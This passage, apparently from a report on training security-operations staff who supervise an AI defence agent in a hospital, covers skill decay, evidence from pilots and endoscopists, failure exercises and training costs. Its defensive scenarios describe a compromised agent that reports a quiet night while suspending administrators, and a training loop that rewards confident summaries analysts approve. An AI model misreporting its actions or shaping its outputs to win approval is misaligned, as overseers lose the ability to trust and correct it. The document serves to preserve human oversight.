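Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. An expert who has only watched the automation for a few years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall things more easily the more often they use them. And people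 come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which they can't do if they only watch.

When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong that calls for unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but will probably be neither. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

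Suppose a SOC analyst handles 12,000 alerts a year, of which 120 are hard and the rest are routine. An agent then takes over 95% of the alerts, all from the routine group, and leaves the analyst 600. The analyst still gets the same 120 hard alerts, but they now make up a fifth of the total instead of a hundredth, and the analyst has only 480 routine alerts to compare them with, down from 11,880.

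Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and practical examples, and reported no new experiment. One example suggests that operators care about losing their skills. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift went back to running the process by hand unless a manager was there.

### Decline, missed learning and lost team knowledge

Bainbridge's argument is mainly about experts whose skills decline. At the hospital, this might be an analyst who used to isolate servers by hand every month but hasn't since the agent was installed. The analyst still knows roughly what to do but hesitates over the order of the steps and forgets that the backup system needs a separate command.

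A newcomer may never learn the skill. According to *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026), junior analysts have usually learned the job by seeing the same phishing trick dozens of times and writing up one familiar case after another, until they know what normal activity looks like and notice when something differs from it. If the agent closes those cases, a refresher course won't help newcomers, because they never learned the skill. Bainbridge (1983) reported a similar worry, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

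A team can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that written records tend to leave out the judgement behind a decision. For example, researchers might write in a paper that they "removed outliers" without explaining how they decided which measurements were errors.

Case notes in a SOC can have the same gap. A note at the hospital might read "expected activity, closed". The analyst who wrote it knows that the X-ray archive copies thousands of files on the first Monday of each month, and that one supplier's engineer always logs in from abroad. Colleagues used to learn these details by asking the analyst about the alerts. Once the agent closes such alerts, nobody asks, and the knowledge is lost when the analyst leaves.

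An organisation can preserve some of this knowledge by putting it into the agent. Analysts in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied rewrote their AI assistant's instructions, presumably recording some things that had previously been only in their heads. But people may rarely read those instructions, and are least likely to have access to them when the assistant is down.

These losses become visible at different speeds. An expert's decline may show within months, and a team can lose unwritten knowledge the day somebody resigns. When junior analysts fail to learn a skill, the gap can stay hidden for years because senior analysts cover for it. A SOC with good senior staff may therefore seem healthy long after its junior analysts have stopped gaining the skills to replace them.

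### Which skills fade fastest

The classic figures on forgetting come from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The paper measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. The loss was 0.01 immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 means the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

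That one-year figure is rough. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of which covered short gaps in practice.

Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones, and less at tasks that depend on speed than at tasks that depend on accuracy.

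Pilots show a similar pattern even though they never stop flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with the main flying aids switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

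The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. When they flew the final approach by hand, they strayed from their assigned speed in 3 of 96 cases and from their assigned altitude in none. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When the computer handled navigation, their altitude misses on arrival averaged under 1,000 feet.

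Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they did not measure a decline. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating the old way, although all reported considerable training in it. The sample is also small, and the 4,686 feet figure is an average of five mistakes.

Still, both sets of results are bad news for security teams. If the pattern carries over to their work, the skills that fade fastest make up most of an analyst's job. Analysts need very little hand-eye skill, but they have to remember procedures, keep track of which steps they have completed, and recognise when something is abnormal. They also have to be accurate, since suspending the wrong account may lock out a doctor.

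Two differences make the comparison uncertain. Analysts who supervise an agent still investigate some cases themselves, so they should forget less than people who stop altogether. But a hospital's network changes more from year to year than a Boeing 747 does, so an analyst who remembers last year's procedure perfectly may still disconnect a server that no longer holds the records.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

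The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

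The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Before it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using AI on other days, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

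Factors other than AI could also explain the fall in the doctors' detection rate. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra workload could explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully account for, and that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

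The results with AI switched on raise a further doubt. After its introduction, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is less than they had found earlier without it. Since trials have generally found that such tools help, something else may have lowered detection on all days. (Doctors who had become less attentive on all days could also produce this result.)

A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

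| Doctors | Before AI | During the AI period | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% without AI, 25.3% with it | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% with AI | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% with AI | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, however, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also can't show whether AI slowed the inexperienced doctors' learning, since no comparable group learned without it. They might have improved more on their own over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases.

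Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may be real but wear off once people work unaided again. Osmani wonders whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had just changed their habits.

A temporary effect would still matter in a SOC, because an analyst who suddenly loses AI support has no time to get back into old habits. If the hospital's agent fails at 2:40 a.m., the analyst, like the Polish doctors, has to manage without AI after using it the day before.

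In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirming. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial weakens the signal. A loss of skill may also be hard to notice while the AI is working. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a year-long study of cancer specialists, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) found that early gains in the specialists' work hid an erosion of their expertise.

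### What security workers report

Swimlane, which sells automation software to SOCs, surveyed 500 security workers in Britain and the United States in August and September 2026. All worked for organisations that already used AI. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills, while 24% said it was limiting them.

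AI had improved job satisfaction for 92% of analysts who felt it was building their skills and 91% of those who felt it was holding them back. Managers therefore can't use satisfaction to tell whether analysts are learning. As Zorz points out, a satisfied analyst may be developing into a senior investigator or just enjoying an easier job.

Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 37% of respondents expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs, and another 10% expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. 41% expected new specialist jobs in overseeing and checking AI. Employers may therefore ask for more experience as the work that used to provide it disappears.

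The survey collected opinions and forecasts, and the company that ran it has an interest in the answers. The survey also left out anyone who had failed to get a first job in a SOC, the people most likely to have missed out on learning.

Self-assessment is a weak guide to skill. In the survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation from an AI. In Microsoft's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the attack that it had wrongly cleared. Nobody tested the survey's respondents, who may be better at spotting errors than these analysts were on one specific task.

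The Microsoft trial tested each analyst only once, so it can't show whether anyone was getting worse. Measuring that would require testing the same analysts without AI several times over a year or more, preferably alongside a similar team that had never used it. Neither the survey nor the trial did this, so this section relies on evidence from pilots and endoscopists, which may not apply to analysts.

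### Whether supervising an agent weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who use agents get worse at overseeing them, as well as at the work itself. Overseeing an agent well means looking for evidence, considering alternatives and doubting plausible answers. People practise all of this when they investigate a case themselves, but much less when they approve an agent's investigation.

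The evidence cited for this comes from several fields. In one study, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions, as measured by sensors on the scalp.

This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not establish it. The programmers' shortcuts show how people supervise agents now, but not that the same people used to do it better. Brain activity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a bad containment decision. The results from pilots also suggest that the phrase is too sweeping. Pilots thought about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the main aids. Their performance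 on the cognitive tasks was related to how much their minds wandered. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping those cognitive skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. Supervision may therefore weaken the skills of analysts who only approve requests, but do much less harm to analysts who work out an answer before looking at the agent's.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and people have to keep up with a plan in progress. Security analysts also learn less from their mistakes than search users do. Someone who clicks on a useless search result knows at once, but an analyst who lets the agent dismiss a real attack may hear about it months later, or never.

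They also describe a possible feedback loop between a weaker supervisor and the agent's training. At the hospital, it could work like this:

1. A tired analyst approves requests more readily when they come with a short, confident summary.
2. The supplier collects these approvals and counts them as evidence that the agent was right.
3. Training on this evidence makes the next version of the agent produce more short, confident summaries.
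4. The analyst finds even less in them to question, and gets even less practice at questioning.

This can happen without anyone intending it. But the loop depends on training the agent on what analysts approved, so a supplier could break it by training the agent on what investigators later found to be true.

### When skill loss is acceptable

Losing a skill may not always be a problem, since people often give up skills when a machine does the job better. If the agent detects more attacks than an analyst, keeping the analyst in practice takes time that could be spent on something more useful. Kott's comparison with the passenger in a self-driving car supports the same conclusion.

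Some evidence from medicine supports this view. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. If a SOC agent outperformed analysts by a similar margin, it would be hard to justify making them keep up every old skill.

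Operators may also gain skills. Nearly six in ten workers in Swimlane's survey said AI had created new opportunities to improve their strategic decision-making. However, some of the new skills depend on the old ones. Somebody who has never investigated an intrusion will struggle to judge whether an agent has investigated one properly. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they have expertise in the field, as well as time, training and authority.

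Whether a particular loss is acceptable depends on what people must do when the agent can't do its job. At the hospital, the agent might be down because of a crash or a faulty update. It might be compromised, meaning an attacker controls it or is feeding it false information. Or it might be working normally but be wrong about one case. The table gives one possible assessment.

| Task | When people must do it | How much skill the hospital can afford to lose |
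|---|---|---|
| Sort reported phishing emails | Agent down | Most of it, if a day's backlog is tolerable |
| Search the logs without help | Agent down or compromised | Some, if tested searches are available on paper |
| Disconnect and reconnect a server by hand | Agent down or compromised | Very little |
| Find out what the agent changed | Agent compromised or wrong | Very little |
| Tell ransomware from a records conversion | Agent down, compromised or wrong | Very little |
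| Decide which wards can work without records | Agent down, compromised or wrong | None |

When the agent is down, one analyst can't protect all 3,000 computers by hand and shouldn't try. The analyst needs to be able to choose the few systems that matter most and protect those. Analysts should prepare for outages even if they are rare, because an attacker who can disable the agent will probably do so just before attacking. If the agent is unavailable for 44 hours a year, a randomly timed attack has only about a 0.5% chance of starting during an outage, but the chance is higher if the attacker causes the outage. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who commented on the Polish study, gave cyberattacks as an example of how doctors might suddenly lose their AI. In a SOC, the analyst may also have to stop the attack that disabled the agent.

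A compromised agent is harder to deal with because it may appear to be working. The analyst has to suspect it, switch it off and work out which of its recent actions to reverse, without relying on its summaries. That means reading the original records, and a hospital whose staff have all forgotten how to do so would have to wait for outside help.

Analysts' skills still matter when an agent outperforms them, because analysts can catch the agent's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent misses 2% of attacks and an analyst working alone misses 20%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the agent misses 20. An analyst who reviews those cases catches 16, so four attacks succeed. If the analyst's skills decline until the analyst misses 60%, 12 attacks succeed, three times as many, even though the agent's performance hasn't changed.

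This calculation assumes that the 20 attacks the agent misses are no harder for the analyst to spot than other attacks. That is more likely to be true if the analyst learned the job by investigating cases than by reading the agent's reports. An analyst who learned from the agent what normal activity looks like will tend to overlook the same attacks it does, and could miss all 20.

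## What operators are taught and how training continues

An analyst who has learned the job only from the agent's reports needs to work on cases the agent hasn't interpreted. Routine work no longer provides enough of these, so the hospital has to include them in a training programme and pay for the time.

In a 2026 opinion article on the website of ISC2, a professional association for security workers, Kale argues that training helps only once the organisation has defined the agent's authority. Kale, an engineer who attends design reviews of AI agents, describes teams that could explain what their agent was for but struggled to explain why it held a particular credential or permission. The hospital should therefore first settle who decides on each action, then use the table of those decisions as its training syllabus.

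### Before the agent goes live

Operators need to learn what the agent may do alone, what it must refer to a person, what it can't detect, how it has failed, and how to stop and reverse it. A supplier can explain this in an afternoon, but the hospital can only tell whether operators have understood it by having them practise.

| What operators learn | How they practise it at the hospital |
|---|---|
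| What the agent may do alone | Predict its action in 20 recorded incidents, then compare |
| What it must refer to a person | Decide such requests within four minutes, with the maintenance schedule open |
| What it can't see | Search the inventory for missing or wrongly labelled machines |
| How it has failed | Investigate its past mistakes, mixed with correct decisions, before learning which are which |
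| How to stop and reverse it | Stop it, reconnect a server and unlock a suspended administrator's account |

The prediction exercise is worth the most time. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) draws on four years of work by a NATO research group and lists the ability to predict a system's behaviour among six dimensions of human control. An analyst may know that the agent can suspend ordinary accounts but not foresee that it will suspend the account of a surgeon who logs in from a conference abroad.

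Lessons about past failures should cover how the agent goes wrong as well as how often. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of getting a language model to triage alerts. Missed attacks were strongly associated with the model not retrieving the records it needed. Asking the model to review its answer in the same context could add new errors instead of correcting old ones. A redesigned agent, which had to state its conclusion before a separate review and needed stronger evidence to close an alert, cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. Analysts should therefore learn to check which records the agent did not retrieve, and not to rely on asking it to reconsider in the same conversation.

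Operators need to know which attackers a reinforcement learning agent trained against, because it may do badly against others. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports that BAE researchers in Britain's ARCD programme found the winning agent from the second CAGE Challenge highly exploitable by attackers that varied their strategy.

The tone of the course may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A launch course that mostly promotes the agent could therefore make oversight worse, while practising corrections until they are quick should help. Analysts also need time to learn how to question the agent. In the seaport exercises that Mohsin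 and colleagues ran, analysts struggled with their assistant's answers at first, and adapted by changing how they phrased their questions.

### What each role needs

Boardman and McNeish call for training for every role involved in deploying and using a system, and for testing commanders as well as operators. At the hospital, four roles need different training.

| Role | Decisions to practise | What can happen without the training |
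|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to approve, reverse or stop an action; how to investigate without the agent | The analyst disconnects the records server during a conversion |
| Shift lead | Which requests to review first; when to take the agent off the network; how to hand over during an incident | Two people undo the same action while urgent requests wait |
| Engineer who sets permissions | What a new permission allows in combination with the old ones; when to restore an earlier version | The agent can suspend the account that people need to reverse its actions |
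| Executive who accepts the risk | How much disruption is acceptable, and on which machines; how to treat an analyst who stops the agent | Analysts expect blame for any missed attack, so they never reconnect anything |

The executive needs the least training time but can't skip it altogether. At the hospital, the executive is the head of IT, who has to judge how much harm a mistaken disconnection would do before the engineer can set a sensible threshold. Someone who has never watched a ward work without patient records will probably misjudge that harm.

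Kale would also give every agent a named human sponsor, who reviews its access, approves new permissions and retires it when nobody needs it any more. Each agent should also have a backup sponsor, and should not keep running on inherited authority after its sponsor leaves the role. At the hospital, the head of IT could be the sponsor. A shift lead would be a better backup than the engineer, because the sponsor has to approve the engineer's changes.

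### Whether it helps to meet failures in training

Some of the most useful evidence comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system automatically regulates oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the aid against tank levels and flow rates, but has to click on each reading to see it while also doing two smaller tasks.

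In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that an aid could fail with both warning them and letting them experience failures. They warned all 23 engineering students in their analysis and told them to cross-check the aid. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the later test, it dealt correctly with nine faults before missing the tenth. It then missed another and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

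| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed fault. By the second, the two groups were almost equal, presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. In a SOC, the first miss could be a real intrusion, so it is better for operators to learn that lesson on a simulated network.

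But experiencing missed faults in training did not protect people from a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. At the hospital, an exercise about false alarms would therefore not prepare analysts for attacks that the agent misses.

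Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. The students had first practised finding faults by hand and passed a test. Half received a wrong diagnosis when they started working with the aid. At the end of the session, 4.5% of this half (two people) followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others (nine people). In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had met the early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly after the early failure.

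Two hours is short compared with the months between real failures in a SOC, and none of these students supervised a computer network. The experiments are good evidence that experiencing a failure changes what people do next, but they can't show how long the change lasts.

### Why over-trust survives training

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was much more pessimistic. It concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices. Manzey worked on both the review and the Berlin experiments, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

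Both can be right, partly because training can reduce a fault without preventing it entirely. Among the students who had already met a wrong diagnosis, two of 44 still followed the next one. An organisation that trains its analysts well should still expect some of them to accept the agent's mistakes.

The kind of training also matters. Instructions and practice with a reliable aid seem to do little. Among the warned students, 80% overlooked the first fault the aid missed, and many analysts in the phishing trial over-trusted the agent even though Bono had told them its error rates. More specific training worked better in the Berlin experiments, but only for the type of failure that people had encountered.

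Inattention also limits what training can do. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had clicked on every reading they needed to expose it, but four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Teaching those four where to click would not have helped, because they already knew. Training therefore has to be combined with the design measures against over-trust, such as giving the analyst only one thing to judge at a time.

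No published trial seems to have compared security analysts who trained with a failing agent with colleagues who hadn't. Bono's trial had no training group. The hospital would be acting on evidence from students and a simulated spacecraft, so it has reason to measure its own results. The limited evidence is not a reason to delay the exercises, because they do little harm if the trainers run them properly.

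### Exercises in which the agent fails

The hospital can run one exercise a quarter on a simulated network. Together, the year's four exercises should cover an agent that is wrong, absent, compromised or slow.

| Exercise | What the agent does | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | It asks to disconnect the records server during a conversion, then stays silent while an intruder slowly copies records | Refuse the request, and find the intruder in the login records |
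| Absent | It stops working five minutes before ransomware appears | Protect the few most important systems by hand |
| Compromised | It reports a quiet night while suspending administrators one by one | Notice the conflict with the original records, stop the agent and decide what to undo |
| Slow | Its requests arrive ten minutes late, 40 at a time | Work out which requests still matter |

The first exercise contains both an error of commission and an error of omission because, on the Berlin evidence, practice with one doesn't help with the other. The order should change each year so that analysts can't guess which failure is coming.

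In every exercise, the agent should make plenty of correct decisions as well as mistakes. Otherwise analysts will learn to overrule it whenever a trainer is watching. This is a real danger, because people in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues rejected a lot of good advice. The trainer should also tell analysts the agent's real error rate afterwards. If that rate is 0.1%, an exercise with three mistakes in 30 decisions, or 10%, makes it look a hundred times higher.

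Running an exercise mostly takes people's time, because somebody has to play the ward nurse, the records engineer and the supplier's helpline. *EduSOC* (2026), a simulated SOC for students, uses AI to play the incident responders. Trainees can question these characters but still have to interpret the evidence themselves. The hospital could use AI characters too, though a person should test each one first to check that it doesn't give away the answer.

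### Working without the agent

An analyst won't learn what normal activity looks like from four exercises a year. To teach this, the hospital can hide the agent's output from one analyst for two hours a month while the agent continues to protect the network. The analyst investigates real alerts from the original records and writes down a conclusion before seeing what the agent decided. The session has to take place on a day shift, when somebody else is on duty, and should include many routine alerts as well as unusual ones.

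One result from Microsoft's phishing trial supports this kind of practice. Analysts with a year's experience or less found eight or nine percentage points more of the attacks than senior analysts did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, recent practice mattered more than seniority on this task.

Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, tried a form of practice that needs no security software. Members of a commercial SOC had told them that analysts who change jobs lose their skill with a particular tool but keep the ability to approach an incident and connect the evidence. The researchers call this ability "non-perishable". They built a network of 15 virtual machines, attacked it twice, and turned the records into two investigations, one of a data theft that used forged login tickets and one of a ransomware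 attack.

Twenty-five students took part in five sessions, with 20 hours of documented observation. They started with a description of the suspected attack, a network diagram and a list of who was allowed to use which machine. They had to request any further records, and in the first investigation a researcher asked them to explain each request before handing over a simplified version. At the end they wrote a report on what had happened, how to repair the damage and how they had reasoned. Many spotted the signs of the first attack well within the time allowed and wanted more logs, so the researchers made the second investigation harder.

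The study had no untrained comparison group, and only four students took part in both investigations, so it can't show how long the skill lasts. The idea of a non-perishable skill is also hard to reconcile with the older finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. The format is still worth copying, because asking "why do you want that log?" reveals an analyst's reasoning, which a correct answer alone doesn't, and a shift lead can run such a session on paper. These sessions won't teach anyone the command that reconnects a server, so the hospital also needs short drills for that.

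### Reviewing errors and retraining after changes

Once a month, the team should review a few of the agent's recent mistakes, including at least one missed attack and one false alarm. For each mistake, the analysts first see only what was on the screen at the time and decide what they would have done. They then discuss which record would have revealed the error and how quickly they could have opened it. If the meeting becomes a search for someone to blame, people will stop reporting mistakes. Boardman and McNeish want organisations to have ways of reporting mistakes and losses of human control. They also want user feedback to continue throughout a system's life, particularly after someone retrains a model or deploys it in a new environment.

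Analysts may still act on old habits after an agent is updated, even when a notice explains what changed. To find cases worth practising, the engineer can run last month's alerts through both versions of the agent and select those on which they disagree, since the rest don't show the change. If the versions disagree on 40 of 3,000 alerts, the analysts can practise predicting the new version's decision on ten of those 40.

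Before the agent is given a new permission, every analyst should have shown on the simulated network that they can reverse the action it allows. For example, each analyst should have restored a suspended administrator's account before the agent may suspend such accounts. If any analyst can't do this, the permission should be delayed.

### How often to practise

How often a skill needs practice depends on how fast it fades and how often the job calls for it. There seem to be no published decay rates for SOC skills. The wider evidence suggests a large loss after a year without practice, so an annual refresher is probably too rare for anything that analysts must do without warning. The hospital can make a rough estimate of its own by testing the same people twice:

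longest safe gap = (score after training − lowest acceptable score) ÷ points lost per month

Suppose analysts get 95% of the steps right after learning to reconnect a server, but 85% after six months without practice. They have lost about 1.7 points a month. If the lowest acceptable score is 90%, they can go about three months (5 ÷ 1.7) without practice. This assumes they forget at a steady rate. If they forget faster at first, three months is too long, so the hospital should test them again after the first interval and shorten it if necessary.

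Real incidents also count as practice if the analyst handles them without the agent. If each analyst handles an average of *u* such incidents a year, at random times, the chance that an analyst goes longer than a safe gap of *T* years without one is e^(−*uT*), where e is about 2.718. With four incidents a year and a safe gap of three months, *uT* is 1 and the chance is 37%. The table uses illustrative figures.

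| Skill | Real uses a year, per analyst | Longest safe gap | Chance of a longer gap | Scheduled practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a wrongly suspended account | 30 | 3 months | Under 0.1% | None |
| Tell ransomware from a records conversion | 4 | 3 months | 37% | Every quarter |
| Investigate an alert without the agent | 2 | 1 month | 85% | Every month |
| Disconnect and reconnect a server by hand | 1 | 2 months | 85% | Every two months |
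| Stop the agent and undo its actions | 0.5 | 2 months | 92% | Every two months |
| Decide which wards can work without records | 0.2 | 6 months | 90% | Twice a year |

The uses have to be counted per analyst because an incident gives practice mainly to whoever is on duty. If the hospital's six analysts reconnect six servers a year between them, each does it once on average, and some may not do it at all. Team exercises have the same problem because the most confident person tends to take the keyboard, so each analyst should do the drills alone.

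### What armed forces and employers are doing

In November 2026, Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon chief information officer's office, said that AI would be "a fundamental requirement in training" for all of the department's cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). The department has 79 defined cybersecurity positions and a cyber workforce of about 240,000, and is 24,000 people short. Gorak also wants to choose recruits by testing them on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, where they would have AI to help them and a strict time limit.

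Gorak gave no details about the AI training, so it could cover anything from writing better prompts to overriding a faulty agent. A timed test that allows AI mainly rewards people who use it quickly. The Pentagon would learn more about how well people can supervise an agent if the AI gave wrong answers in one task and was unavailable in another.

General knowledge of AI may not be enough either. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice, but that people's knowledge and experience of AI made no clear difference. They could have missed a small effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that an AI course alone would give the Pentagon's staff whatever protected the cadets.

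Civilian employers have the same shortage of AI skills. Kale cites ISC2's 2025 workforce study, in which 41% of respondents named AI as a skills need, more than any other subject. Kale also says that analysts who used to investigate an alert and choose the response now review whether the agent's decision was within its scope and whether it referred the right cases to a person. Kale considers this a quite different mental task that needs different training. That is true, but the new task still depends on the old skills, so analysts need both kinds of training.

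One project in Britain's ARCD programme, by the company Tulpa, set out to build a console for managing defence agents at different levels of autonomy. The console lets users configure an agent and set its policy, monitor it, correct its behaviour while it runs, shut it down and review what it did. A trainer could use the same sequence as a lesson plan. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that military users working with the programme evaluated such prototypes, to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption. A console could achieve both goals and still leave its users worse at catching the agent's mistakes, and the report gives no results on that.

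Another ARCD project developed a "first aid" agent for equipment that units may use without a cyber specialist, such as drones. The agent contains an attack by itself or recommends a step that a non-expert can understand, to gain time for a proper repair. Non-experts can't learn to investigate intrusions in a short course. It would be more realistic to teach them what each step will do to the drone, when to refuse it and whom to call.

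The NATO group's work is most useful to someone writing a contract, because Boardman and McNeish give example requirements for buyers to adapt. One requires the supplier to provide training environments where staff can learn how the system behaves, and where its limits are, under realistic operating conditions. Most suppliers will find this easier to provide if the customer asks before signing. The hospital could ask for a copy of its agent that the engineer can make slow, wrong or silent on demand, which would remove most of the technical work from its exercises. Their paper covers military systems and isn't official British policy, but nothing in this requirement is specific to the armed forces.

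### One year at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's team consists of six analysts, two shift leads, one engineer and the head of IT. An hour costs $75 for an analyst, $90 for a shift lead or the engineer, and $150 for the head of IT. Each quarterly exercise takes four hours, including the discussion afterwards, and the hospital runs it twice so that half the team can stay on duty. The engineer has to attend both times.

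| Hours per person in the first year | Analyst | Shift lead | Engineer | Head of IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course before deployment | 24 | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| Work without the agent | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Drills (stopping the agent, reconnecting a server) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Exercises on the simulated network | 16 | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Reviews of the agent's errors | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Practice after changes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
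| Preparing exercises and drills | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **Total per person** | **88** | **80** | **152** | **14** |
| **Cost for everyone in the role** | **$39,600** | **$14,400** | **$13,680** | **$2,100** |

The first year takes 854 hours and costs about $70,000 in staff time. Later years, which don't include the initial course, take 634 hours and cost about $52,000. An analyst who works 1,700 hours a year would spend about 5% of that time on training in the first year and 4% after that. The actual cost is a little lower, because analysts handle real alerts while they work without the agent. Software and the supplier's fees would be extra.

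If wrongly disconnecting the records server costs $500,000, preventing one such mistake about every nine and a half years would cover the programme's costs in later years. The training might also prevent some successful attacks. Nobody has measured whether this kind of training prevents either in a hospital.

The plan assumes that analysts already know how to investigate. A newcomer who has never investigated by hand needs far more unaided work, perhaps one day a week for the first six months. That adds about 208 hours, or $15,600, for each new analyst.

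If the hospital had to make cuts, it should cut the drills and exercises last. They take each analyst 22 hours a year and prepare the night analyst for times when the agent has failed and nobody else is there to help.

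## How to test whether operators still have control

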